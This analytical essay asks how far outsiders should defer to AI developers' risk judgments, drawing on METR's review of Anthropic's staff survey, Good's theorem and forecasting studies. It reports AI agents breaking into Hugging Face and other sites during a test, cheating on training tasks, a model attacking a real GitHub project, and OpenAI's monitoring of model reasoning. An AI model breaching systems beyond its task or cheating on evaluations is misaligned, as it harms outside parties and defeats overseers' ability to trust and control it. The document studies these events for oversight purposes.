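OpenAI now uses models far more widely to monitor other models' written reasoning. It says this system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew exactly what to look for. Monitoring would also mainly help ensure that records are read, but in June staff had read the relevant record and let the test continue. Under a new rule that addresses this problem more directly, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

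### What the logs made possible

Nobody could have reconstructed the whole attack without OpenAI's logs. Hugging Face itself recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from 9 to 13 July, using logs on a code sandbox, which gave it a detailed account of what had happened to its own systems. But it could not see the earlier message board, the June alert inside OpenAI, or the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. Both August reports rely on OpenAI's records for these.

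OpenAI could also use the logs to investigate questions nobody had asked at the time. After the attack, it searched millions of past runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that produced the research model. It also checked a claim by ExploitGym's creators that some of the tasks are impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Outsiders could read the creators' claim, but only OpenAI could connect it with the agents' behavior.

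A developer can also rerun the model. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute and Anthropic published analyses on 23 October. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the transcript and found that it began the attack in 83% of the reruns, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The transcript alone showed only that Mythos 5 had done this once, so the reruns were needed to show that it was prone to doing so and that the other three models were much less prone.

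An outside body had run this test, so the developer was not the only one with first-hand evidence. Wijk and colleagues were in a weaker position at OpenAI because they could not run the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

A developer's information advantage is partly an ability to find things out. Once OpenAI had a reason to look, it connected its logs to the attack in about a day, which no outsider could have done. This is a good reason to take a developer's findings seriously after it has investigated, but a much weaker reason to accept its general assurances before it has looked.

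### Not knowing and not telling

A long gap between an event and its disclosure can mean that the developer didn't know, or that it knew and kept quiet. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's delay was almost entirely because it didn't know. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and announced it publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). But this is only weak evidence of candour, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation, so OpenAI could hardly have expected to stay unidentified for long.

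Anthropic's July disclosure is better evidence. The company told the public within about nine days of starting its review, and two of the victims had noticed nothing. Disclosing the fourth breach took longer, between 9 and 39 days from discovery, but Anthropic spent part of that time searching the 481 million transcripts. The Medicare case has a similar range, 10 to 40 days, but the dates alone do not show whether OpenAI spent that time investigating or waiting.

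Google's delay cannot be divided in this way, because its confirmation in September shows only that the company knew by then. It may have known since May. The confirmation followed a press report, which is some reason to suspect that Google knew earlier and stayed silent, but a reporter's question may instead have prompted the company to check its records.

The message board falls somewhere in between. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team saw it around 26 May and that the public first heard of it about ten weeks later, at a security conference on 5 August. If OpenAI's account is right, the leaders responsible did not know about the board for at least the first six of those weeks, so the company could hardly have decided to conceal it during that time.

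Another case is plainly about candour. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* carries a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and several other sites. OpenAI knew what had happened but chose not to disclose it until Reuters made it public, so an outsider relying on the company's statements would have been misinformed.

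To tell the two kinds of delay apart, outsiders need to know when the developer understood what had happened, and that date usually comes from the developer. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI had handled its investigation, which was outside the scope they had agreed with the company. OpenAI also set the study period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May, and it could redact non-public information from their report. Their findings neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's account of what its leaders knew in early July.

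METR's agreement with Anthropic, announced on 9 September, is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets METR talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The two sides could extend the initial eight-week term. METR does not appear to have published any findings yet.

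## Whether better-informed people judge the risk better

The second premise of the argument for deferring is that people with more evidence judge better. Even if a developer has read and understood its records, whether its judgment is the best available depends on this premise. A well-known theorem supports something close to it, but only for perfect reasoners. Studies of managers, students and programmers suggest that for real people, whether more evidence improves judgment depends a good deal on the question.

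### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds the idea earlier, in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

In an invented example, an official has to decide whether to allow the release of a model that she thinks has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Allowing a safe model is worth 10 units, allowing a dangerous one is worth −100, and blocking the release is worth 0. If she decides now, allowing the release has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so she blocks it and gets 0.

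Now she gets the result of a free test that 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones fail. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 2.4% and she allows the release. If it fails, the chance rises to about 47% and she blocks it. Her expected value is now 0.81 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 6.1, so the test is worth 6.1 units to her.

Good's proof generalizes this. Let EU(A | e) be the expected value of an act A once the evidence has turned out to be e. Then:

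- value of deciding now = the largest value, over all acts A, of Σ P(e) × EU(A | e)
- value of looking first = Σ P(e) × (the largest value, over all acts A, of EU(A | e))

The second quantity can't be smaller, because someone who looks first can still choose what she would have chosen without looking. It is larger if some result could lead her to a better choice. She can still be unlucky. In the example, there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, passes the test and gets released.

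Schwarz says in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the conclusion is clearly false if stated without the proof's assumptions. For instance, gathering the evidence must have no downside, and it must not affect the events on which the outcome depends. OpenAI's cybersecurity test in July 2026 did not meet the first condition, because the agents taking it broke into Hugging Face.

Both versions of the theorem also assume that the reasoner changes her mind by the right amount. Good's version covers someone who learns facts for certain, and *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends it to someone whose evidence is uncertain. Suppose the official treats a pass as reassuring and blames any failure on a faulty test. She then allows the release whatever the result, for an expected value of −1. Without the test she would have blocked the release, for a value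 of 0, so the extra evidence has made her decision worse.

A selected sample can do the same. Suppose someone reran the test until the model passed and showed her only the pass. Every model would eventually pass this way, so she learns nothing from the result. If she treats it as an ordinary pass, she will think allowing the release is worth about 7.3 units, when it is still worth −1.

The evidence also has to bear on the risk being judged. If a test measures whether a model can write malware, but the real danger is that the model helps people make biological weapons, a pass should barely change anyone's estimate of that danger. Seeing the result makes a person's judgment worse unless she notices the mismatch, in which case she can ignore the result and lose nothing.

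Even when all of this holds, Good compared one person with evidence to the same person without it, whereas deference involves two people, who may start from different estimates. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 0.1%, while the official still starts at 10%. The model fails the test. The developer should now put the chance at about 0.8% and, by the values in the example, should release the model. The official, who hasn't seen the result, would block it. The developer has more evidence and has updated perfectly, but whether it made the better decision depends on which starting estimate was more reasonable, which can't be determined from the test.

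### Anthropic's survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is a useful check on these assumptions because METR reviewed the report's claim about automated research using some of the private evidence. Anthropic could no longer rule out much with its internal test suites, so its judgment that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research depended mainly on its survey of 16 technical staff.

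METR (2026) published two versions of its review in May. One covered the report as Anthropic first published it, and the other assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections. In both versions, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

Anthropic asked staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in tooling. The lowest answer they could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. The result would have been the same if all sixteen had thought the chance was 40%, which would be a poor reason for calling the risk very low. METR rated this a significant issue, meaning one that adds real uncertainty to a claim without overturning the main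 conclusion.

Five of the sixteen first gave some other answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. They may well have misread the question, but Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have corrected anyone who misread the question in the reassuring direction. METR thought people might also feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form. It rated this a minor issue and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

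One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic still wrote in its report that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold, which counted a missing answer as a no. METR suggested the more accurate summary that, after follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

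Staff could also tell what the survey was for. Anthropic had called it the "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the AI Safety Level that would bring stricter safeguards. It told staff in bold at the top that their answers were "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR didn't think mentioning the purpose was inappropriate, but thought the wording could make people somewhat more likely to understate what the model could do.

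METR rated the small sample a minor issue as well. Anthropic had made some effort to get a representative group by including people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. But even if a tenth of its technical staff had thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of sixteen would have had about a 19% chance of missing all of them.

METR's remaining objections would apply even to a perfect survey, because they concern the question Anthropic chose to ask. Anthropic tried to rule out a dangerous acceleration of research by showing that the model couldn't fully automate it. METR replied that progress could become far faster without full automation, if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, assuming that models would automate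 it before, say, weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. METR did not investigate this in depth because it lacked expertise in some of those fields.

### Agreeing with the conclusion and rejecting the evidence

METR writes that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the original report. Anthropic had privately sent it more information, including an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this meaningful but still insufficient. Outside evidence led it to agree. Its own evaluations of the model contributed, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

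So someone who deferred to Anthropic in February would have reached the same conclusion that METR reached in May. This counts only slightly in Anthropic's favour. No earlier model had been able to automate AI research, so a company that always answered "not yet" without testing anything would also have been right. To rely on a method of judging risk, an outsider needs some reason to think it would have given a different result if the model had been dangerous. Anthropic's survey might well have given the same result for a dangerous model, because the lowest answer available was "below 50%" and only the worrying replies were followed up.

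This also limits how much an outsider can rely on Hardwig's argument, which depends on the expert having good reasons. METR examined Anthropic's reasons, including some that the public can't see, and found that they did not support such a confident claim. A reader who had trusted Anthropic on the assumption that it had strong private evidence would have been wrong about that evidence, though right about the risk. Someone could reply that Anthropic's staff used the model every day and had a sense of its limits that they never wrote down. This may be true, and could be why they were right, but a reviewer can hardly check it.

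By the time of the review, outsiders didn't need to defer on this point, because METR's estimates of how long a task the model could handle were public and anyone could look for reports of automated laboratories. In February, just after the model came out, outsiders had much less evidence. For a model that stays inside the company, they might never get this kind of evidence. METR notes that its review does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was holding back that spring. If METR had reviewed a similar survey about Mythos, it would not have had months of public use to make up for the survey's weaknesses.

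METR expected Anthropic to correct the report in two places. One correction would make clear that a respondent had never directly answered the main question. The other would add the word "modest" to the description of the tooling improvements, because staff had judged only what modest improvements could do and the report implied something broader. METR also recommended that future surveys:

- offer an answer such as "<1% chance", or let people give any percentage
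- include more people, and say how long they had used the model and with what access
- use neutral wording

METR also wanted Anthropic to track other signs of progress, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it without redactions.

The expected corrections would make the survey's result more accurate but not much stronger as evidence. They also would not address METR's point about partial automation, which soon became more pressing. In February, Anthropic tentatively estimated that progress had been fairly steady. METR later estimated that the pace had nearly doubled in October 2025, four months before Anthropic's report, though METR drew partly on models that did not exist in February. According to SiliconANGLE, by August Anthropic thought its models were speeding up its research but did not consider this a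 risk. Webull (2026) reports that Anthropic at that point rated the overall risk from automated research as low, saying its models did not meet its threshold for additional safeguards.

### When insiders forecast better

Anthropic's staff are hard to assess as judges of catastrophic risk because nobody can score their answers. Forecasts of company profits are easier to score because companies report the actual figure every year. *Do Managers Always Know Better* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' forecasts of their own company's annual earnings per share with those of outside stock analysts.

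Managers did better when their own decisions affected earnings in ways outsiders would struggle to anticipate, for example when the company had unusually high inventories or spare capacity, or was making a loss. Analysts did better when a company's earnings moved with wider economic factors such as GDP or energy costs. When earnings moved with the rest of the industry, neither group had a clear advantage, although analysts have a reputation as industry specialists.

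Managers forecast better than analysts when the result depended on what was happening inside the company, and worse when it depended on the wider economy. If AI developers are similar, they should be better than outsiders at judging whether a safeguard works on their own model, but may be no better at judging how an economy or a terrorist group will respond to it. The comparison probably overstates insiders' forecasting skill a little, because managers can take steps to make their earnings match their forecast.

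The study also covers only forecasts for a single year. *Managers' Forecasts of Long-Term Growth in Earnings* finds that managers' long-term forecasts of earnings growth averaged 15%, while actual growth averaged 3%. Managers were even more optimistic than analysts, whose forecasts were also too high. Some managers may have been trying to impress investors, although wanting to keep their credibility would give them a reason to be truthful. These figures can't show how much of the error came from poor judgment and how much from salesmanship.

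Students predicting when they will finish their own work have less reason to mislead anyone. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they would hand them in. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 29.7% finished by their best-estimate date. When asked to assume that everything went as poorly as it possibly could, the students predicted 48.6 days on average, and fewer than half finished by their own worst-case date.

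These students knew more about their theses than anyone else did. They probably also knew that such projects often finish late, since students in a separate classroom survey said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected. When other students thought aloud while making predictions, they mostly described how the work would go and said little about how similar work had gone before. In another experiment, the optimism disappeared when students had to connect their past experience with their prediction. The students therefore erred in how they used what they knew, and a developer could avoid the same error by checking how its earlier forecasts had turned out.

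Observers predicting how long somebody else would take made more use of that person's past record, but they overestimated the time. Neglecting part of the evidence makes insiders too optimistic, and it may make outsiders who rely on past cases too pessimistic.

Although the students' predicted times were wrong, they correlated at 0.77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer usually did. If AI developers resemble them, their comparisons deserve more trust than their absolute ratings. For example, nobody in Anthropic's survey thought that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the step before it. That comparison would be easier to accept from insiders than a rating of "very low" risk, which uses a scale that nobody has been able to test.

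### A trial in which nearly everyone guessed wrong

The sixteen Anthropic staff also estimated how much more productive the model made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work in the same time. A trial METR had run made it doubt that people can judge this well.

METR published that trial in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

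The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI.

The programmers were insiders who knew the code, had chosen the tasks and had just done the work, but they still got the direction of the effect wrong. METR also asked outside experts for forecasts, and they did worse, with economists predicting a 39% cut in time and machine-learning researchers 38%. An outsider who rejected the programmers' estimate in favor of the economists' would have ended up further from the truth.

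Assigning tasks at random and timing them gave the right answer. Insiders and outsiders can both do this, but a developer is often in the best position to, because it has the newest models and the staff who use them. Outsiders therefore have more reason to accept a developer's report of a measured effect than its report of what its staff believe, even if the same people are involved.

The slowdown may not have lasted. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Programmers who had also been in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no speed-up. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to take part, or held back certain tasks, if they might have to work without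 AI. This left METR with a selected sample, the same problem that can mislead Good's reasoner. Given these later results, the 2025 finding is a poor reason to dismiss programmers who say in late 2026 that AI makes them faster.

Anthropic's staff could still be overestimating the effect. In February, the median respondent claimed to be twice as productive. Webull reports that in August, with stronger models, Anthropic still did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, though it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. The staff and the company could both be right, since a researcher who writes code in half the time may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But the staff's estimates don't measure how fast the company's research was moving.

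### Which parts of a risk estimate favour insiders

A developer that calls a risk "very low" is combining several judgments, and it has better evidence for some than for others. In the case of automated research, one can split the estimate in two:

P(catastrophe) = P(the model can automate research) × P(catastrophe, if it can)

This leaves out METR's worry about partial automation, but it is close to how Anthropic reasoned. The first factor mostly concerns a particular system. Anthropic can run the model on its own research problems, watch where it fails and try better tooling. Like managers with full warehouses, its staff know things outsiders would struggle to guess. Their opinion on this factor deserves considerable weight, and more when it rests on a well-designed test than on a survey.

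Anthropic has little private evidence about the second factor, because how governments would react to a sudden lead in AI, or whether rivals would slow down, depends on the world outside the company. In its February report, Anthropic called impacts of this size "at least plausible" if AI could automate nearly all research. But it also wrote that the probabilities were difficult to assess and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood, so outsiders have no specific estimate to defer to.

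Developers have difficulty estimating the risk of rare outcomes, even for their own models. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and the model never does anything dangerous. The true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, because a model with that rate would get through all the tests 5% of the time. At that rate, a model used a million times a day would do something dangerous about 300 times a day. A developer can run far more tests than anyone else, so it has an advantage in finding uncommon failures. But neither developers nor outsiders have past cases to count when estimating the risk of a catastrophe that would happen once, if ever.

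Anyone, inside a company or outside it, can look up other kinds of base rates, such as how often companies' forecasts have come true, how often safeguards have failed in other industries, or how long new technologies take to spread. Buehler's results with students suggest that people absorbed in their own project tend not to consult such base rates, so an outsider may add something useful without seeing any private data.

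An outsider can therefore defer to the developer on one factor and not the other. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its model can automate research, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it can, for an overall risk of 0.2%. An outsider who accepts the 2% but puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% instead of 10% gets 1%. They disagree by less than one percentage point, and might both call the risk low. Now suppose a later model has an 80% chance of being able to automate research, and the outsider again accepts the developer's figure. The developer's overall estimate becomes 8% and the outsider's becomes 40%. They still agree about the model's capabilities. They differ only on how likely catastrophe is if the model can automate research, and the developer's private evidence helps least with that question.

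## What independence is worth against better information

Outsiders usually know less than a developer about its models, but they may be more independent, meaning freer from the interests, pressures and shared assumptions that could bias a judgment. Independence doesn't give them the information they lack about what a model can do, but it can make them more likely to notice when well-informed people are all wrong in the same direction.

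### Three parts of independence

The word covers three things:

- independence of money and career: the person's income, shares and job prospects don't depend on the conclusion
- independence of circle: the person doesn't share friends, training and assumptions with the people whose judgment is in question
- independence of error: one person's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely

A second opinion is worth having when its errors are independent of the errors in the first. This independence is a property of people's estimates, and it is different from having separate sources of money or separate social circles.

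People can be independent in their finances, their social ties or their errors without being independent in the other two. A retired engineer who has sold her shares in a developer has no money at stake, but she may still have lunch with her old colleagues and believe what they tell her. An accountant whom the developer hires to review its safety tests may never have met an AI researcher, but he wants the contract again next year, and if he works only from the company's summary he will repeat its mistakes. Two engineers on the same team share an employer and a social circle, but if one reads the logs of a model's past behaviour and the other runs the model again, their errors may be nearly independent, because a gap in the logs won't affect the rerun.

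People with no financial or personal ties don't necessarily make independent errors. Two professors with no industry funding and no acquaintances in common will make the same mistake if both rely on the same faulty public test.

The evaluator METR states that it has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But Beth Barnes of METR explains that it has to compete with those companies for the same staff. So METR's funding is largely independent of developers, but its staff come from much the same professional circles and could presumably find jobs at the companies they assess.

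Proposed rules for evaluators mostly deal with money and careers. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and recommend public registers of conflicts and a waiting period for anyone moving between auditor and developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that evaluators working inside a developer should keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on the outcome. It also accepts that few people have the expertise, which makes disclosing and managing conflicts especially important. Rotating evaluators would loosen personal ties, but each newcomer would have to learn the developer's systems from the start. None of these rules tests whether the evaluator and the developer tend to make the same mistakes.

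### An insider with a bias and an outsider without one

Suppose someone estimates the same kind of risk many times. The usual measure of how well they do is the average of their squared errors, which splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far off the estimates are on average. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely they scatter around their own average. More evidence should reduce the scatter, but it may do little to reduce a bias that comes from wanting a particular answer.

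Small risks are easier to compare on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where 10% is −1, 1% is −2 and 0.1% is −3. An error of one unit is then a factor of ten. Take an insider whose estimates are too low by 0.7 on average, which is a factor of five, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Take also an outsider with no bias and a standard deviation of 0.8. If the true risk is 1%, about two thirds of the insider's estimates will fall between 0.08% and 0.5%, and about two thirds of the outsider's between 0.16% and 6.3%. Their scores are:

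- insider: (−0.7)² + 0.4² = 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65
- outsider: 0² + 0.8² = 0.64

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured either person's bias or scatter for judgments about AI catastrophe. Even an insider whose better information cuts their variance to a quarter of the outsider's can lose that whole advantage to bias. The insider would score 0.25 with a bias of −0.3, much better than the outsider, but 1.16 with a bias of −1, which is far worse.

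A reader who knew the bias could correct it by adding 0.7 to each of the insider's estimates. Only the scatter would remain, and if the two people's errors are unrelated, the best weights are in proportion to one divided by the variance:

insider's share = (1 ÷ 0.16) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.16 + 1 ÷ 0.64) = 80%

The reader usually has to guess the size of the bias. If that guess has a standard deviation of 0.5, it adds 0.25 to the insider's variance, raising it to 0.41, and the insider's share falls to about 61%.

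| What the reader does | Insider's share | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the insider's estimate as stated | 100% | 0.65 |
| Uses the outsider's estimate alone | 0% | 0.64 |
| Averages the two without correcting anything | 50% | 0.32 |
| Corrects a known bias, then weighs | 80% | 0.13 |
| Corrects an uncertain bias, then weighs | 61% | 0.25 |

Averaging the insider's and outsider's judgments halves the error, even though the outsider is hardly better than the insider and nobody has corrected the insider's bias. If the reader knows that bias exactly, the outsider adds little, because the corrected insider judgment alone would have an error of 0.16. If the correction is uncertain, the insider judgment alone would have an error of 0.41, and adding the outsider's reduces it to 0.25.

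The result also depends heavily on the correction for the insider's bias. Suppose the insider puts the risk at 0.2% and the outsider puts it at 3%. Adding 0.7 to the insider's figure on the logarithmic scale raises it to 1%. Averaging the two on that scale then gives about 1.2% if the insider gets 80% of the weight, and about 1.5% if the insider gets 61%. Both results are at least six times the insider's original estimate, and most of the increase comes from correcting the bias rather than from including the outsider's estimate.

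A reader can correct a bias with confidence only after seeing how earlier estimates turned out. Someone who knows how far managers' long-term earnings forecasts have overshot, for example, can adjust the next one downward. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so a reader can only borrow a figure from another field or guess from the developer's interests, which indicate the direction of a bias better than its size. The 61% case is therefore closer to an outsider's real position than the 80% case, though the true share could be well above or below either.

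### Why sixteen insiders may count as two

It is tempting to think that a developer can make up for one employee's errors by asking many employees. This works only as far as their errors differ. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth no more than some smaller number of independent ones. If n people are equally good at estimating, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation r, the equivalent number of independent people is:

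n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, sixteen people are worth 16 ÷ 8.5, or about 1.9, independent ones. The developer can't raise that number to 2 by asking more people. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, gives a milder example in which ten similar experts provide as much information as two or three independent ones, which implies a correlation of about a third. It warns that businesses can mistake close agreement among such experts for certainty.

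Nobody knows how correlated the judgments of the sixteen staff in Anthropic's survey were, but they had the same employer and were judging the same model. METR criticized the small sample. If the correlation were 0.5, though, asking 160 people instead of 16 would raise the equivalent number of independent judgments only from 1.9 to 1.99.

Experts' errors can be correlated even when nobody pressures them to agree. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share information, as when two engineers have read the same test report. A developer could lower the correlation by giving staff different evidence to examine and collecting their estimates before they talk to each other.

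Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias that everyone shares. If all sixteen insiders have the bias and scatter in the example, with a correlation of 0.5, adding fifteen colleagues to one insider lowers the score only from 0.65 to about 0.575. Adding one unbiased outsider instead, whose errors are unrelated to the insider's, lowers it to 0.32.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

The calculation treats an expert's opinion as something to weigh, which some philosophers think is the wrong way to treat an authority. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) traces their view to Joseph Raz, who developed it for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski, who applied it to belief. Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgment gives a person a reason that replaces their other reasons on the matter. They still have those reasons but should not count them. In her comparison, a driver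 who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry.

Raz's argument is about track records. Suppose I am wrong more often than the authority, and I decide to give its opinion extra weight without always following it. I do as well as the authority in cases where I end up agreeing with it, but I still make mistakes at my old, higher rate in cases where I disagree. I can do as well as the authority overall only by always following it.

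Suppose a developer answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, an outsider answers 70 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the developer will be right on about 27 of those. The outsider gets 90 questions right if he always defers, but about 80 if he sticks to his own answer on a random half of the disagreements.

Lackey replies that always following an expert doesn't require setting one's own reasons aside, since a person could count the expert's opinion as evidence so strong that it always outweighs their own reasons. She also thinks that other rules do better than always following, such as following the expert except when you know the expert is wrong. If the outsider in the example can pick out three of the seven questions on which he is right and the developer is wrong, he gets 93 right. He has to use his own reasons to pick them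 out, and Zagzebski tells him not to count those reasons.

Zagzebski allows that an outrageous claim can be a reason to stop treating someone as an authority. Lackey objects that people recognize a claim as outrageous by weighing it against what else they know. She also worries about closed communities, whose members may sincerely judge that they do best by believing their leaders. In her view, an expert is an advisor whose testimony is one more piece of evidence, though often a strong one.

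Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, offers a better defence of replacement. An expert has probably already considered whatever a layperson knows about the subject. If the layperson adds that knowledge to the expert's verdict, she counts it twice and moves away from the better judgment. Grundmann limits the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think any of the following:

- that she has evidence on the subject that the expert lacks
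- that the expert's verdict draws on considerations from outside the subject
- that the same evidence could rationally support different answers

He thinks these conditions usually hold, and even when they do, a layperson may use evidence from outside the subject, such as what other experts believe.

The weighing formula gives Grundmann's answer in the case he has in mind. If the outsider knows only part of what an unbiased insider knows, their errors overlap, and with the standard deviations in the example the correlation is 0.5. The insider should then get all the weight instead of 80%. But if the insider also has a bias that the reader can correct only roughly, again with a standard deviation of 0.5, the insider's share falls to (0.64 − 0.16) ÷ (0.41 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.16), or about 66%, where 0.16 measures the overlap. The outsider gets about a third of the weight solely because he is free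 of the insider's bias, even though he knows nothing that the insider doesn't.

A developer's secret data cause problems for both views. In early 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. A reader is justified in replacing his own reasons with that judgment only if Grundmann's conditions hold, and secrecy makes it hard to tell whether they do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) noted some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, so outsiders had evidence that the assessment lacked. The evidence also probably permits more than one rational answer. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus in the field.

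A reader who can't see a developer's data also has trouble weighing its judgment against his own evidence, because he doesn't know how much of that evidence the developer has already used. If he lowers his estimate of the risk because of Anthropic's report, and lowers it again because of a reassuring public benchmark that Anthropic also relied on, he has counted the benchmark twice. But if he ignores the benchmark and Anthropic never looked at it, he has left out relevant evidence. Developers could help by listing the evidence behind a judgment, even if they kept its contents secret.

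METR was better able to weigh the evidence because it could ask Anthropic questions. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of them. It also told METR privately that one test, which measured whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more likely to suspect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Someone who had just adopted Anthropic's conclusion could not have made both adjustments.

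Lackey thinks an expert should be able to explain and defend what she asserts. She imagines a cancer doctor who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely because a competent colleague said so, without having seen the test results. The doctor may know that the diagnosis is correct, but she can't explain or defend it, so Lackey thinks she shouldn't flatly assert it. A developer has seen its own results and can defend its verdict to anyone it gives access to them. But the public gets little more explanation than the patient does, because of confidentiality rather than ignorance.

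Lackey further objects in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* that an expert who wants to exploit people benefits if they set aside their own reasons for doubt. Hexsel defends a narrower version of the replacement view and argues that it leaves nobody defenseless against such experts. Grundmann would let a layperson reject a verdict because of separate evidence that the expert had taken a bribe. He also grants that weak evidence of expertise only partly displaces a person's own reasons, which brings the replacement view close to the view that people should weigh expert opinion alongside their own reasons. An outsider who can't check a developer's results seldom has more than weak evidence that it judges catastrophic risk well, so on that subject he should weigh its opinion and not let it replace his own. If the developer reports only a model's score on a private test, the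 outsider has no rival evidence, and under both views he should accept the score unless he suspects a lie.

### What counts against outsiders

The calculation assumes that the outsider has no bias, but real outsiders do. Some also know much less than the example assumes. If the outsider's standard deviation were 1.2 instead of 0.8, his share of the weight against an insider with an uncertain bias would fall from 39% to about 22%. Ignorance can also cause bias. In METR's 2025 trial, the outside experts overestimated AI's help by even more than the programmers did.

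Outsiders have interests of their own. A charity that raises money to prevent AI disasters has a reason to think them likely, and a reporter may get more readers with a frightening story. A professor who has called AI overhyped for ten years has a reason to dismiss a test that suggests otherwise. METR describes its mission partly as providing early warnings, which might incline it to find dangers, but it agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". That is some evidence that METR isn't habitually alarmist, though an evaluator that wants to be invited back also has a reason to agree with the developer.

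Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluation typically happens when a developer opts in or pays for it, so the developer controls the terms. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, whereas METR takes no payment from developers for evaluations. METR does use a significant amount of free model access from them, and its confidentiality policy (2026) restricts what its staff may say about developers based on private information.

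*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes how people who rely on a company's resources can feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access, even if nobody censors them. It adds that an evaluator must also be able to run and repeat tests over time. In a joint exercise in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute designed tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running the models. An institute in that position may be unable to check the results, even if it can speak freely.

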